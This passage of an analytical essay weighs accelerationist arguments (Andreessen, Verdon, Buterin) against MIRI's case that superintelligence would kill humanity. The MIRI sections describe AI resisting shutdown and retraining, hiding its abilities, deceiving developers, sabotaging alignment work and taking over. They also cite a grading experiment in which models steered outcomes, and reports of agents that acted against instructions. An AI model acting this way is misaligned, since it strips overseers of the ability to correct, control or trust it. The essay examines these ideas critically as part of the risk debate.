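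An accelerationist who wants humans to remain doesn't need that belief, but she does need to believe that competition selects for good outcomes. This has to be true where a failure would be permanent, even if it isn't true of every product. The record of markets is least helpful in those cases, because buyers learn from failures that they survive.

Both of them need the belief that *control fails*, which has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, control can't slow AI at all, which makes calling for acceleration as pointless as calling for restraint. A campaigner for speed therefore needs the weaker version, in which control does slow AI but does more harm than good. Holding it takes only a judgement that the harm is larger on average, not certainty. Verdon's examples are the OpenAI board, a few of whose members nearly brought the company down in November 2023, and the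 green movements whose campaigns against nuclear power, he says, left Germany dependent on Russia for energy. If he has described them correctly, they show that restraint can go badly wrong, but two cases chosen by a critic of restraint can't show how often it does.

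## The economic and political case for speed

Most people who want AI to advance quickly argue from economics and rivalry between states rather than from thermodynamics. The investor Marc Andreessen has made their case at greatest length. In June 2023 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended the argument to technology in general and listed Verdon's pseudonym first among its "patron saints". The firm still promotes the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) re-released a conversation about it on New Year's Day.

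Andreessen claims that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to conflict resolution. He thinks people have a moral obligation to develop and spread AI because it would give everybody more intelligence.

### Delay costs lives

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes and pandemics.

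The argument for speed works well for finished products. If a regulator takes two years longer than necessary to approve a self-driving car that crashes half as often as human drivers, people will die in crashes that the car would have prevented, even though no official meant to harm them. Regulators also have an incentive to delay, because the public blames them for approving dangerous products but seldom notices when they hold up safe ones.

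Slowing the training of more capable general models leads to more deaths only if the lack of those models is what delays cures. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and 500 are already waiting to be tested. If AI discovers another 500, they won't save anyone for years, and an accelerationist would do better to campaign for more trials. But if no drugs are waiting, discovering a drug a year later delays the cure by a year, however long the trials take.

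Andreessen also has to believe that speed prevents more deaths than it causes. Anyone who counts deaths from delay as murder should count deaths from haste the same way. He needs to be right only on average about ordinary accidents, but for an accident that killed everyone, he would have to be confident that going faster adds very little to its probability (how little depends on how many people would die from a year of delay). He thinks it adds nothing, because he considers the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error". The argument from delay therefore depends heavily on whether he is right to dismiss that idea.

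### How quickly the benefits could come

The benefits lost to delay also depend on how much AI would speed up the economy. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (2025), doubts forecasts that superintelligence will raise growth in rich countries from 2 or 3 percent a year to 10, 15 or 20 percent. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines will become smarter than people, but he doesn't think a shortage of intelligence holds growth back.

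Fukuyama gives the example of a poor city without clean water. Engineers already know how to build a good water system. But residents don't want to pay for it, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to having the streets dug up, and armed gangs make money by reselling water. He says a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but could not overcome them. He also expects physical products to need many rounds of building and testing, and natural resources to run short.

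The economist Charles Jones is less dismissive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, which has averaged about 2 percent a year in the United States for 150 years. But he expects "weak links", the steps that remain slow, to limit growth. For example, desktop computer users have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. According to Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, reasons like these suggest that the effect will be modest for at least a decade or two.

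Weak links limit how much AI can speed up production. Suppose a product takes ten months to develop, four for design and six for building and testing. If AI makes design instantaneous, development still takes six months, so the firm works 1.67 times as fast. Spread over 20 years, that gain comes to about 2.6 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent a year over the same period would raise output 6.7-fold, and growth of 20 percent would raise it 38-fold. Reaching either rate would require a technology that also shortened building and testing.

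Past forecasts of accelerating growth give some reason for doubt. Andreessen defines accelerationism as deliberately driving technology forward to fulfil the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances feed on themselves. Kurzweil's version of the law implied that US growth should have been above 3.5 percent a year from about 2002. A writer at the think tank FAI plotted the actual figures up to 2024 and found that they didn't match this prediction. Even James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, finds it absurd that the scenario *AI 2040* has the economy doubling every year for several years, though he accepts that superintelligence may come fairly soon (*FP! Week In Review #41*, 2026).

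Fukuyama goes too far when he says that no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how material objects behave. He mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers used to work out through slow laboratory experiments. A reader replied beneath his essay that political obstacles also give way when people see others living better, or when someone can make a profit. A machine that surpassed humans at persuasion and planning might well overcome resistance from a water gang or a finance minister. The benefits could then come sooner, but the machine might also escape the control of the people responsible for it. Accelerationists who expect explosive growth therefore need AI to be powerful enough to overcome human obstacles, which makes it harder to dismiss the doomers.

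### The record of past panics

In the a16z essay, Andreessen says every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He concedes that a panic can still be about a real danger, since many technologies have done harm. But he thinks people should discount warnings about AI because similar warnings have been wrong before.

One problem with his cases is that an archive of panics leaves out the warnings that came true. In the 1920s, for example, doctors warned that adding lead to petrol would poison the public, and it did for decades.

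A bigger problem is that AI may not belong in this *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Cars and radios did nothing unless a person used them. Andreessen believes that AI is the same, and writes that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system doesn't need to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program works reliably towards checkmate. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, points to a string of news reports about AI agents that acted against instructions and hacked into companies. Hyams is on the board of a political group that campaigns for restrictions on AI, but the incidents are real. They show that the comparison with toasters is a poor one, though not that AI will try to kill anybody. Andreessen's own expectation that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world" also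 weakens the comparison.

He would need to be very sure that AI belongs with the earlier technologies. Suppose he is 80 percent sure, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent if he is right and 10 percent if he is wrong. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2.1 percent, and 96 percent of that comes from the possibility that he is wrong. Adding more examples of needless panic to the archive would hardly change the result.

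The historical record is more relevant to jobs. Andreessen points out that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever, despite the panics over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. A writer for NonZero Newsletter objects that people feared outsourcing would move jobs from countries like the United States to countries like China, and global totals don't show whether that happened. Still, machines have replaced particular kinds of work for two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment, which is decent evidence about the effects of machines that do some human tasks.

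Andreessen extends the argument to machines that can do all human work. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. The principle doesn't determine how much the others will earn. If a machine can do an hour of a person's work for 50 cents, few employers will pay a person more than that. Andreessen replies that prices would collapse along with wages, but the price of land might not. He must therefore believe either that people will stay better than machines at something valuable or that the owners of the machines will share the proceeds.

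### Who bears the cost of mistakes

Like Verdon, Andreessen thinks many people experimenting independently do better than a central authority deciding for them. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner has all the information that prices reflect. That point is one of the better-supported claims in economics, and it explains why no ministry should decide which businesses use AI and for what.

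However, the information that matters for AI safety is held by a few companies rather than spread among millions of buyers. These companies know what their most capable unreleased systems can do, and customers can't observe it. Setting a limit also requires much less knowledge than running an economy.

The manifesto also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, and the rest goes to society. If that is right, markets supply too little innovation and governments have good reason to encourage it. But the harm from innovation also falls mostly on other people. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so it has no more financial reason to prevent an accident that would end civilisation than one that would only bankrupt it. Anyone who relies on market discipline has to believe that a civilisation-ending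 accident is unlikely, or that some other authority will guard against it.

Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power. He blames its slow growth on the Precautionary Principle, which roughly says that people should restrain a technology until they have good evidence of its safety. He gets part of the history wrong, because the principle is usually traced to West German environmental law and was not mainly about nuclear power. But fear of reactors did help keep coal plants running, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have, so caution can be deadly. The example is less helpful in deciding how cautious to be about AI, because the same physics also produced nuclear weapons, and few people think governments should have left the spread of those weapons to the market.

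Supporters of speed don't always favour letting each state experiment with its own laws. NonZero Newsletter's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* discusses a planned White House order against state AI laws. Accelerationists supported the order because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow and one large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. They preferred a single national policy because they thought coordination sometimes matters more than variety, and people who want an international agreement on AI make the same argument.

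### Regulation and the large firms

Andreessen says the campaign for AI regulation unites "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms taken from Prohibition in the United States. In his usage, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), the Baptists sincerely fear the technology and the Bootleggers exploit that fear. Andreessen says the Bootleggers usually win, and that large companies end up with rules that keep out competitors. In October 2025, while still advising the White House, David Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

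Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones because many compliance costs are fixed. A rule that costs $5 million a year to follow takes 0.01 percent of a firm's revenue if it brings in $50 billion a year, and half if it brings in $10 million. This is a good argument against rules with high fixed costs, but lawmakers can avoid the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for instance, places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million.

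Andreessen's evidence is that the largest American banks grew after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which was meant to curb them. This doesn't show that the law caused their growth, because he doesn't compare it with how they would have fared without the law. He also says that anyone who earns a salary for raising fears about AI is probably a Bootlegger. By that standard, an investor whose firm backs AI companies would be one too. Neither side's income determines whether a warning is true, and Andreessen accepts that the Baptists may sometimes be right.

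This argument requires less certainty than the others. A person can judge each proposed rule separately, and needs only to think that it would probably do more harm through lost competition than good through safety. That doesn't justify opposing all regulation. Fukuyama, who argued for an AI regulator in June 2026, describes both Sacks and Andreessen as opponents of any AI regulation, and reports that the risk of cyberattacks had by then changed minds in Washington. Andreessen's 2023 essay left a little more room for government action. He wanted governments to prosecute crimes committed with AI and ban any harmful new uses. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023) reports that his plan would let companies build quickly but bar them from capturing regulators, which would take a fairly strong government to enforce.

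### The race with China

Andreessen ends his essay with what he considers the greatest risk, that China will win "global AI dominance". He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that model. He concludes that the West should push AI development as hard as it can, as President Reagan built up American strength against the Soviet Union.

Politicians respond to the argument about competition with China more than to any other. Marc Andreessen has said that his AI policy conversations in Washington change when someone mentions China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). In 2025 Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, said of the AI race with China, "We must win" (Semafor, 2025, *The US 'must win' the AI race with China*). That November, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker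 Nvidia, said China was going to win, then explained that it was only just behind and that America had to race ahead. He has also argued that America wins when developers everywhere build on American chips, which his company sells.

The strength of the argument depends on whether China would stop if the United States did. To use invented numbers, suppose the United States assigns a value of 100 to winning with AI it can control, −50 to losing, 20 to a deal under which both countries slow down, and −1,000 to AI that escapes everyone's control. Let p be the chance that a race ends in loss of control.

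If China will race whatever happens, the United States does better to race too, because holding back would guarantee defeat without reducing the danger. If China would keep to a deal, breaking it and racing alone is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p to the United States, which exceeds the deal's value of 20 only when the risk, p, is below about 7 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher should want the deal, even if they care only about the US national interest.

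The argument therefore depends mostly on the belief that China won't stop, which Andreessen asserts without discussing what an agreement might look like. A country can keep racing during negotiations without being certain of this, but refusing to negotiate at all would require near certainty that talks would fail or that China would use them to catch up. Hyams wants the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority. Reagan, whom Andreessen takes as his model, built up arms but also negotiated, and in 1987 he agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles.

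The example also assumes that slowing down would leave China's progress unaffected. Andreessen has given a reason to doubt this. Fortune (2024) reports his worry that security at American AI labs is so poor that China could steal their secrets, as Soviet spies stole those of the atomic bomb. If he is right, every advance in California also speeds up China, and better locks would protect the American lead more than faster research would. It is also hard to reconcile the race with his claim that AI is "like air" and nobody can control its spread. No country could keep a lasting lead in something like that. (The most advanced systems aren't like air, because training them takes enormous numbers of chips and large data centres.)

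Finally, winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it builds. Someone who thinks AI developers can't yet do that will expect the winner to be the first to lose control. The argument for racing therefore depends on confidence that American developers can control their AI, as well as on distrust of the Chinese government.

### Modest and strong optimism

In 2022, the philosopher John Danaher examined what techno-optimists have to believe and defined techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Peter Königs rejects this definition in a reply. A weaker definition, which Danaher had considered and rejected, requires only that technology makes things better. The difference matters because a vaccine can improve life in a country at war without making it a good place to live.

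Danaher concluded that strong forms of optimism are hard to justify. He defended a modest form, which holds that technology can help good to prevail if people make the right choices about it. Andreessen's manifesto contains both forms. He says that more technology can solve any material problem and that the upward spiral of markets and invention never ends. But he also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and we are responsible for it.

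The strong form would require near-certainty about all future inventions. Even that wouldn't show that AI should be developed faster, because technology can be good overall while some technologies are bad. The modest form is much easier to believe, but it doesn't favour speed. If the outcome depends on people's choices, testing a system before releasing it fits that optimism as well as building it does.

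The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of many claims about AI, objects that it isn't enough to be optimistic about AI's benefits without working to reduce its risks. Andreessen can reply that he wants major efforts to use AI in cyberdefence and against biological threats. But these efforts address the misuse of AI by bad people. He proposes nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI because he is certain that it can't happen.

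### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with a proposal called d/acc. The *d* stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has made life much better and that governments and large companies shouldn't control all of it. But he thinks people should choose which technologies to speed up, and favour those that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

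Buterin prefers defence partly because it reduces the need for central authority. If anyone can start a pandemic with a cheap kit, governments will want to watch everyone, but they will have less need to if filtered air and rapid vaccines can stop most outbreaks. Andreessen also wants AI for defence, but he expects a world full of AI to be safer without anyone slowing the dangerous parts, while Buterin doesn't assume that defence will keep up by itself.

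It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Suppose an AI system can find a flaw in widely used software within an hour, and companies take 30 days to install a fix. Speeding up the search helps attackers, who need only one flaw, while speeding up the fixes helps defenders. The same system could do both, so d/acc requires people to predict how others will use a technology. D/acc also offers less protection against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses defenders had missed.

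But d/acc requires little confidence about the future. Clean air and secure software are worth having even if AI never threatens humanity, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent can support them as readily as someone who puts it at 50 percent.

Whether d/acc is still accelerationism depends on what its supporters would do about the most powerful AI systems. It is possible to speed up defence without slowing anything else down. But in January 2025 Buterin went further, discussing whether to make AI developers and users liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Andreessen rules out any such measure. Someone who accepts Buterin's proposal is an accelerationist about vaccines and software security, but not about AI as a whole.

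## The case that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, expects AI to kill humanity unless governments stop companies from building superintelligence. Andreessen dismisses the idea of AI killing humanity as a category error. *The Problem*, an online essay by MIRI's staff, sets out the institute's argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

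MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a slightly different claim, about what happens once somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The 90 percent figure also has to allow for the chance that nobody manages to build one. If that chance is 5 percent, a superintelligence would have to be about 95 percent likely to kill everyone for the total to reach 90 percent.

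Some people at MIRI seem even more certain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that their real figure is around 95 to 99 percent. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, writes that Yudkowsky told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

### From capable machines to extinction

The argument starts with the claim that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. MIRI points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, but a company can build a bigger AI by connecting more chips. Few of MIRI's critics dispute this step. But Go has exact rules, and a program can practise by playing itself millions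 of times, which it can't do with wars or elections, so the example is better evidence that machines can pass humans than that they will do so quickly at everything.

MIRI argues that an AI able to solve long, difficult problems will behave as if it has goals, meaning only that it will keep changing the world in ways that lead to a particular result. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, adjusts to whatever its opponent does and keeps working toward checkmate, though it has no feelings about winning. Similarly, to be useful, a system that had to get a bridge built over five years would need to work around strikes, bankrupt suppliers and refused permits.

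People can also be obstacles to an AI's goal. An AI can't finish its task if humans switch it off, and it will stop working towards its present goal if they retrain it to pursue a different one. MIRI says that a capable system with almost any goal therefore has reason to resist both, even without a fear of death, and to gain resources and influence.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. In a note added when he republished the review, the reviewer concedes that a newer experiment by Anthropic might support them. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would bring the punishment. They were evidently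 steering towards an outcome instead of just grading. But that outcome was sparing somebody from punishment, which humans often want too, and steering one grade is very different from pursuing a plan for years.

Persistence also differs from refusing to stop. A good builder works around every obstacle but still stops when the client cancels the job. An AI could behave the same way if its developers knew how to make it.

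The third step in MIRI's argument is that developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they choose. They adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, from *inner alignment*, getting the chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat its trainer. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with a whip, but it doesn't learn to care whether the trainer lives.

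The fourth step is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people to stop them from building a rival, to use the resources they live on, or as a by-product of heat and waste from its factories. MIRI compares this to builders ignoring the crabgrass on a construction site. MIRI thinks people would lose the conflict because a superintelligence would be at least like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans. Such a nation would do about two centuries of thinking every week, though MIRI accepts that experiments would slow it down.

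Finally, developers would have to get all this right the first time they built an AI that could defeat humanity. With most technologies, engineers learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of such an AI.

### Predicting the result without the moves

MIRI predicts that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but doesn't claim to know how. Similarly, it is easy to predict that the chess engine Stockfish will win, but nobody can say in advance how, since anyone who could foresee all its moves could play as well as it does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than we do.

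People often make good predictions of this kind. An ice cube dropped into hot tea will melt, although no one can trace the path of a single molecule. That prediction is safe because nearly all the ways the molecules could move end with melted ice, and physicists have a well-tested rule for counting those ways. The prediction about Stockfish is safe because the program has a long record against strong players and people know what it is designed to do.

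Superior skill doesn't always win, however. At noughts and crosses, the cleverest possible machine can only draw against a careful ten-year-old, because the game is too simple for more skill to help. And a beginner with a king and queen who has learned the method will beat Stockfish if it has only its king left. Before predicting that the cleverer side will win, we have to know that extra skill can affect the result and that the cleverer side's position isn't already lost.

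The world is far more complicated than noughts and crosses, and MIRI argues that it offers even more room for skill than chess. But humans start with all the power stations, factories and armies. Kraus argues that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that companies and biology labs could make a takeover harder by improving security and having cheap AI systems monitor the clever ones. Clara Collier reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the comments on that reply, Collier says every biologist she has asked doubts that an AI could design the necessary organisms without long rounds of real experiments. She also says no particular IQ would let a system take over the world, because whether it could depends on what everyone else does.

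Yudkowsky and Soares answer this with a story in their book. An AI called Sable releases a disease that gives people cancer, and a desperate world hands it vast computing power to look for cures. In chess terms, humans give the AI its queen and rooks. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and make itself indispensable before it acts. The chess comparison is therefore much more convincing if AI already runs the factories and armies than if a company has just finished training its first superintelligence.

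Even then, the chess comparison only helps predict who would win a conflict. The rules of chess guarantee a conflict, but whether a superintelligence would be in conflict with people depends on its goals, so MIRI has to argue separately that it would be.

### Lottery tickets and goals

Not knowing what a superintelligence would want doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. MIRI rightly compares that inference to thinking a lottery ticket has a 50 percent chance of winning because it will either win or lose. Splitting the future into "good" and "bad" would give a good outcome a probability of one half, but splitting it into "good", "bad for humans" and "bad for all life" would give it one third, even though nothing about the world has changed.

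MIRI then says that most of the goals an AI could have would be very bad for us. This is plausible as a claim about possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with strange purposes would no more happen to fill the future with flourishing people than we would happen to build houses from a prime number of stones.

Counting possible goals gives a probability only if every goal is equally likely. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet most of the strings in a library make sense, because writers don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, since they train it on human writing and then reward it for being helpful.

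MIRI replies that training selects for behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. A man who loves a company and a man who needs the salary may give the same answers in a job interview. Suppose training eliminates all but 100 of a million possible goals because the others lead to visibly bad conduct, and is equally likely to end in any of the 100. If 99 of them would be fatal in a superintelligence, the risk is 99 percent, but if only five would be, it is 5 percent. The risk depends on which goals are left, not on how many there were at the start, and nobody has measured which are left.

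In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that systems trained on human writing will pick up human values and ways of thinking. She notes that when AI systems have harmed people, the motives have been familiar. Chatbots, for example, flatter users because flattery keeps them talking. In 2023, a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney tried to break up a journalist's marriage, and Collier compares it to a jealous ex-girlfriend. A MIRI researcher who replied to Collier doubts that Sydney had human motives, or that it was even an agent. His doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who treats such incidents as evidence of alien goals.

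It also isn't obvious that an AI with the wrong goals would bother to kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares can't explain why humans keep monkeys around. MIRI's own example is horses. When cars replaced them, people turned surplus horses into glue, and how many survived depended on how much people cared about them. So a superintelligence would have to care about humans at least a little for us to survive. That requires much less than perfect alignment, since an AI with the resources of a galaxy would lose almost nothing by sparing one planet. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might care about something slightly different from actual people, in which case even a lot of concern wouldn't save us.

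### Evolution as a precedent

Their best-known reason for expecting this comes from human evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of an organism's genes, including copies carried by its relatives, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Yet hardly anybody wants that, because humans evolved to want things like sugar, status and sex, which used to go along with having descendants. Once people were clever enough to invent sweets and contraception, they could satisfy those desires without having descendants.

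Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to an imaginary chatbot called Mink, which its developers train to keep users engaged. According to Astral Codex Ten, they describe several things Mink might do as a superintelligence. It might lock people up and make them chat with delight all day. It might kill people because it prefers artificial partners who are more delightful. It might find meaningless strings of text more stimulating than any conversation, as a person can find opioids more stimulating than ordinary pleasures. Or it might like angry partners, for no reason anyone could have guessed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications at once.

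Kraus replies that no engineer was in charge of evolution. Nobody could pause it, see how humans were turning out, test them in unusual situations and make changes. Evolution also didn't have to produce something that customers would buy and European law would allow. Verdon's dog breeders may be a closer precedent in this respect, although they had the advantage of being smarter than the dogs.

MIRI accepts that AI training is less random than evolution. One defender responded to similar criticism from the philosopher William MacAskill by restating the argument without evolution. Training a system to succeed tends to give it a jumble of drives that happen to produce success in combination. Today's AI systems show signs of such a jumble, and when developers fix some bad behaviour, they seem to cover up the cause instead of removing it. For example, a restriction may hold in English but fail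 when the user switches to Portuguese.

That version is better because researchers can test its claims. The human case shows that a simple target can produce a mind that wants other things, and it suggests how. But one case can't show that the same thing will happen 95 times in 100.

Collier finds it suspicious that new facts never change the conclusion. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and concluded that its values would end up alien. Now that developers grow AI systems from data, he gives this as a reason to expect alien values. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The MIRI researcher answers that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, which was the old argument, and that nobody knows how to train them in either. Both arguments can be right, but then learning that developers grow AI shouldn't have raised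 anyone's confidence in disaster by much, since MIRI would have expected disaster anyway.

### Testing an AI that could win

Kraus's engineers are an advantage only if their tests work. MIRI thinks the tests will fail when they matter most. While an AI is too weak to take over, it does best by behaving well, whether its goals are good or bad, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which they are. MIRI compares this to giving a man power in a board game, while he knows you are watching, to find out whether he would abuse real power. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the problem using the book's comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have been lost because they failed to anticipate something.

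Collier says this argument needs a sudden leap in AI's ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. If AI improves steadily, she argues, people will get more than one attempt, because they can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Kraus also finds no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to kill everyone.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the MIRI researcher denies that the argument needs a sudden leap in AI capability. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. What engineers know about spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would get only one attempt. So he thinks present safety research is relevant but insufficient. A comment quoted beneath *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a shift from failures people can learn from to a point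 where "failure kills the observer", however gradually AI gets there. The reply to MacAskill illustrates this with a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day and thinks this prevents a coup. There will still be a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's loyalty before then is little evidence that he will stay loyal.

The general's case does show that gradual progress isn't enough to make testing safe. However, it is true by definition that there is a first day on which a coup would succeed, if there ever is one. How much the earlier days reveal is a factual matter, and Collier's answer beneath the post presses it. If Sable merely does more of what earlier models did, then studying their failures should help to contain it. If it does something new, the story depends on a leap after all. Astral Codex Ten has the same complaint about the story, in which a newly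 invented technique makes one AI dangerous overnight. (Defenders of the book reply that the technique is no bigger an advance than those between recent generations of AI.)

An AI would also have to judge its moment well. If 100 systems with bad goals each had a 3 percent chance of striking too early, there would be about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97^100) that at least one would do so and give people a warning. But many of these systems might be copies of one model and make the same judgement, so the real chance could be much lower. MIRI also expects developers to waste such warnings. If they punish a system in training for having dangerous thoughts, it may learn to hide them.

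People do sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as the first crew to try landing on the Moon did after earlier missions had rehearsed almost everything except the landing. MIRI would say that those engineers understood gravity, whereas nobody understands neural networks, and that an AI may try to deceive the people building it. These are good reasons to expect a worse record than Apollo's, but they don't establish that the attempt is almost certain to fail. Collier answers that the book needs to show that present methods *will* fail, and she thinks it shows only that they *might*. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. Even *Book Review*, a sympathetic post on the forum GreaterWrong, would add "probably" before "dies".

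### Getting AI to do the aligning

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI could help with alignment research. MacAskill imagines this happening in stages. People would align an AI a little below human level, then use it to help align one at human level, then use both to help align the next. The gap at each stage would be small, and the researchers would become more capable along with the systems they were studying.

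Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help people see inside neural networks, but say that researchers could see a problem without being able to fix it. They think an AI able to solve alignment would be "too smart, too dangerous" to trust. The reply to MacAskill says researchers would probably instead get an AI that was as stumped as they are, visibly led them nowhere, was confidently wrong, or understood that helping them was against its own interests and sabotaged the work.

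The list leaves out an AI that is helpful and right. To exclude it, MIRI has to assume that AIs won't be able to do alignment research before they are able and willing to deceive people. Abilities don't always arrive together. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but can't plan a deception. But alignment research may need much broader understanding than protein folding does, and AI companies are trying to build systems that are good at everything.

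The other difficulty is checking the answers. Some answers are much easier to check than to find, like those to a hard crossword that takes a week to fill in and a minute to check. But a patient who gets a clever doctor's advice on how to live to 100 can't check it for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is like the doctor's advice, and claim that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this bold, and it is too strong as it stands, since researchers can test some proposals on weaker systems. Whether such tests are enough raises the dispute about the general again.

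There might also be very little time. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger acceleration. Speeding up safety research equally might make up for the shorter time, but people would still have to read the results and decide what to trust, and they wouldn't think any faster than before.

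MacAskill mainly asks how anyone can be confident that all this work, including help from AI, will be insufficient. One reader responded by asking how anyone can be confident that it will be sufficient. That would be a fair challenge to someone who claimed that AI was safe, but MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1 and 40 percent, with his own guess towards the lower end. He can doubt that a plan has a 95 percent chance of failing without being sure that it will work.

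### How five steps could add up to 90 percent

These disputes matter for MIRI's figure because extinction, as MIRI describes it, requires every step to hold. If the five steps were independent, the probability of all of them would be the five probabilities multiplied together:

| Probability of each step | Probability that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 98% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |

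So somebody who found each step 90 percent likely, and thought of herself as agreeing with MIRI about everything, would put the chance of extinction at only 59 percent. One doubtful step has a large effect too. With four steps at 98 percent and the other at 70 percent, the total is about 65 percent. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied similar steps, arrived at a much lower figure than MIRI's.)

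Yudkowsky warns against this kind of calculation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's method gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

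Yudkowsky argues that Silver failed to fully imagine a world in which Trump had already won four times. In that world, Silver's whole picture of Trump would have been wrong, and the later stages would have looked much easier. Yudkowsky adds that people often forget there may be several routes to an outcome. He says they also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

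MIRI's steps are connected in a similar way. MIRI thinks that solving long problems and pursuing goals are nearly the same thing, so an AI that surpasses humans at everything will have goals. And if developers can't see what is going on inside a system, it is more likely both that its goals are wrong and that nobody notices in time. These connections raise the probability that all five steps hold. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that MIRI's general picture of AI is correct, in which case all five steps hold. If it is wrong, each step has a 50 percent chance, independently of the others. Each step then has a 95 percent probability (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). Multiplying those five probabilities would give 77 percent, but the probability that all five steps hold is just over 90 percent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^5).

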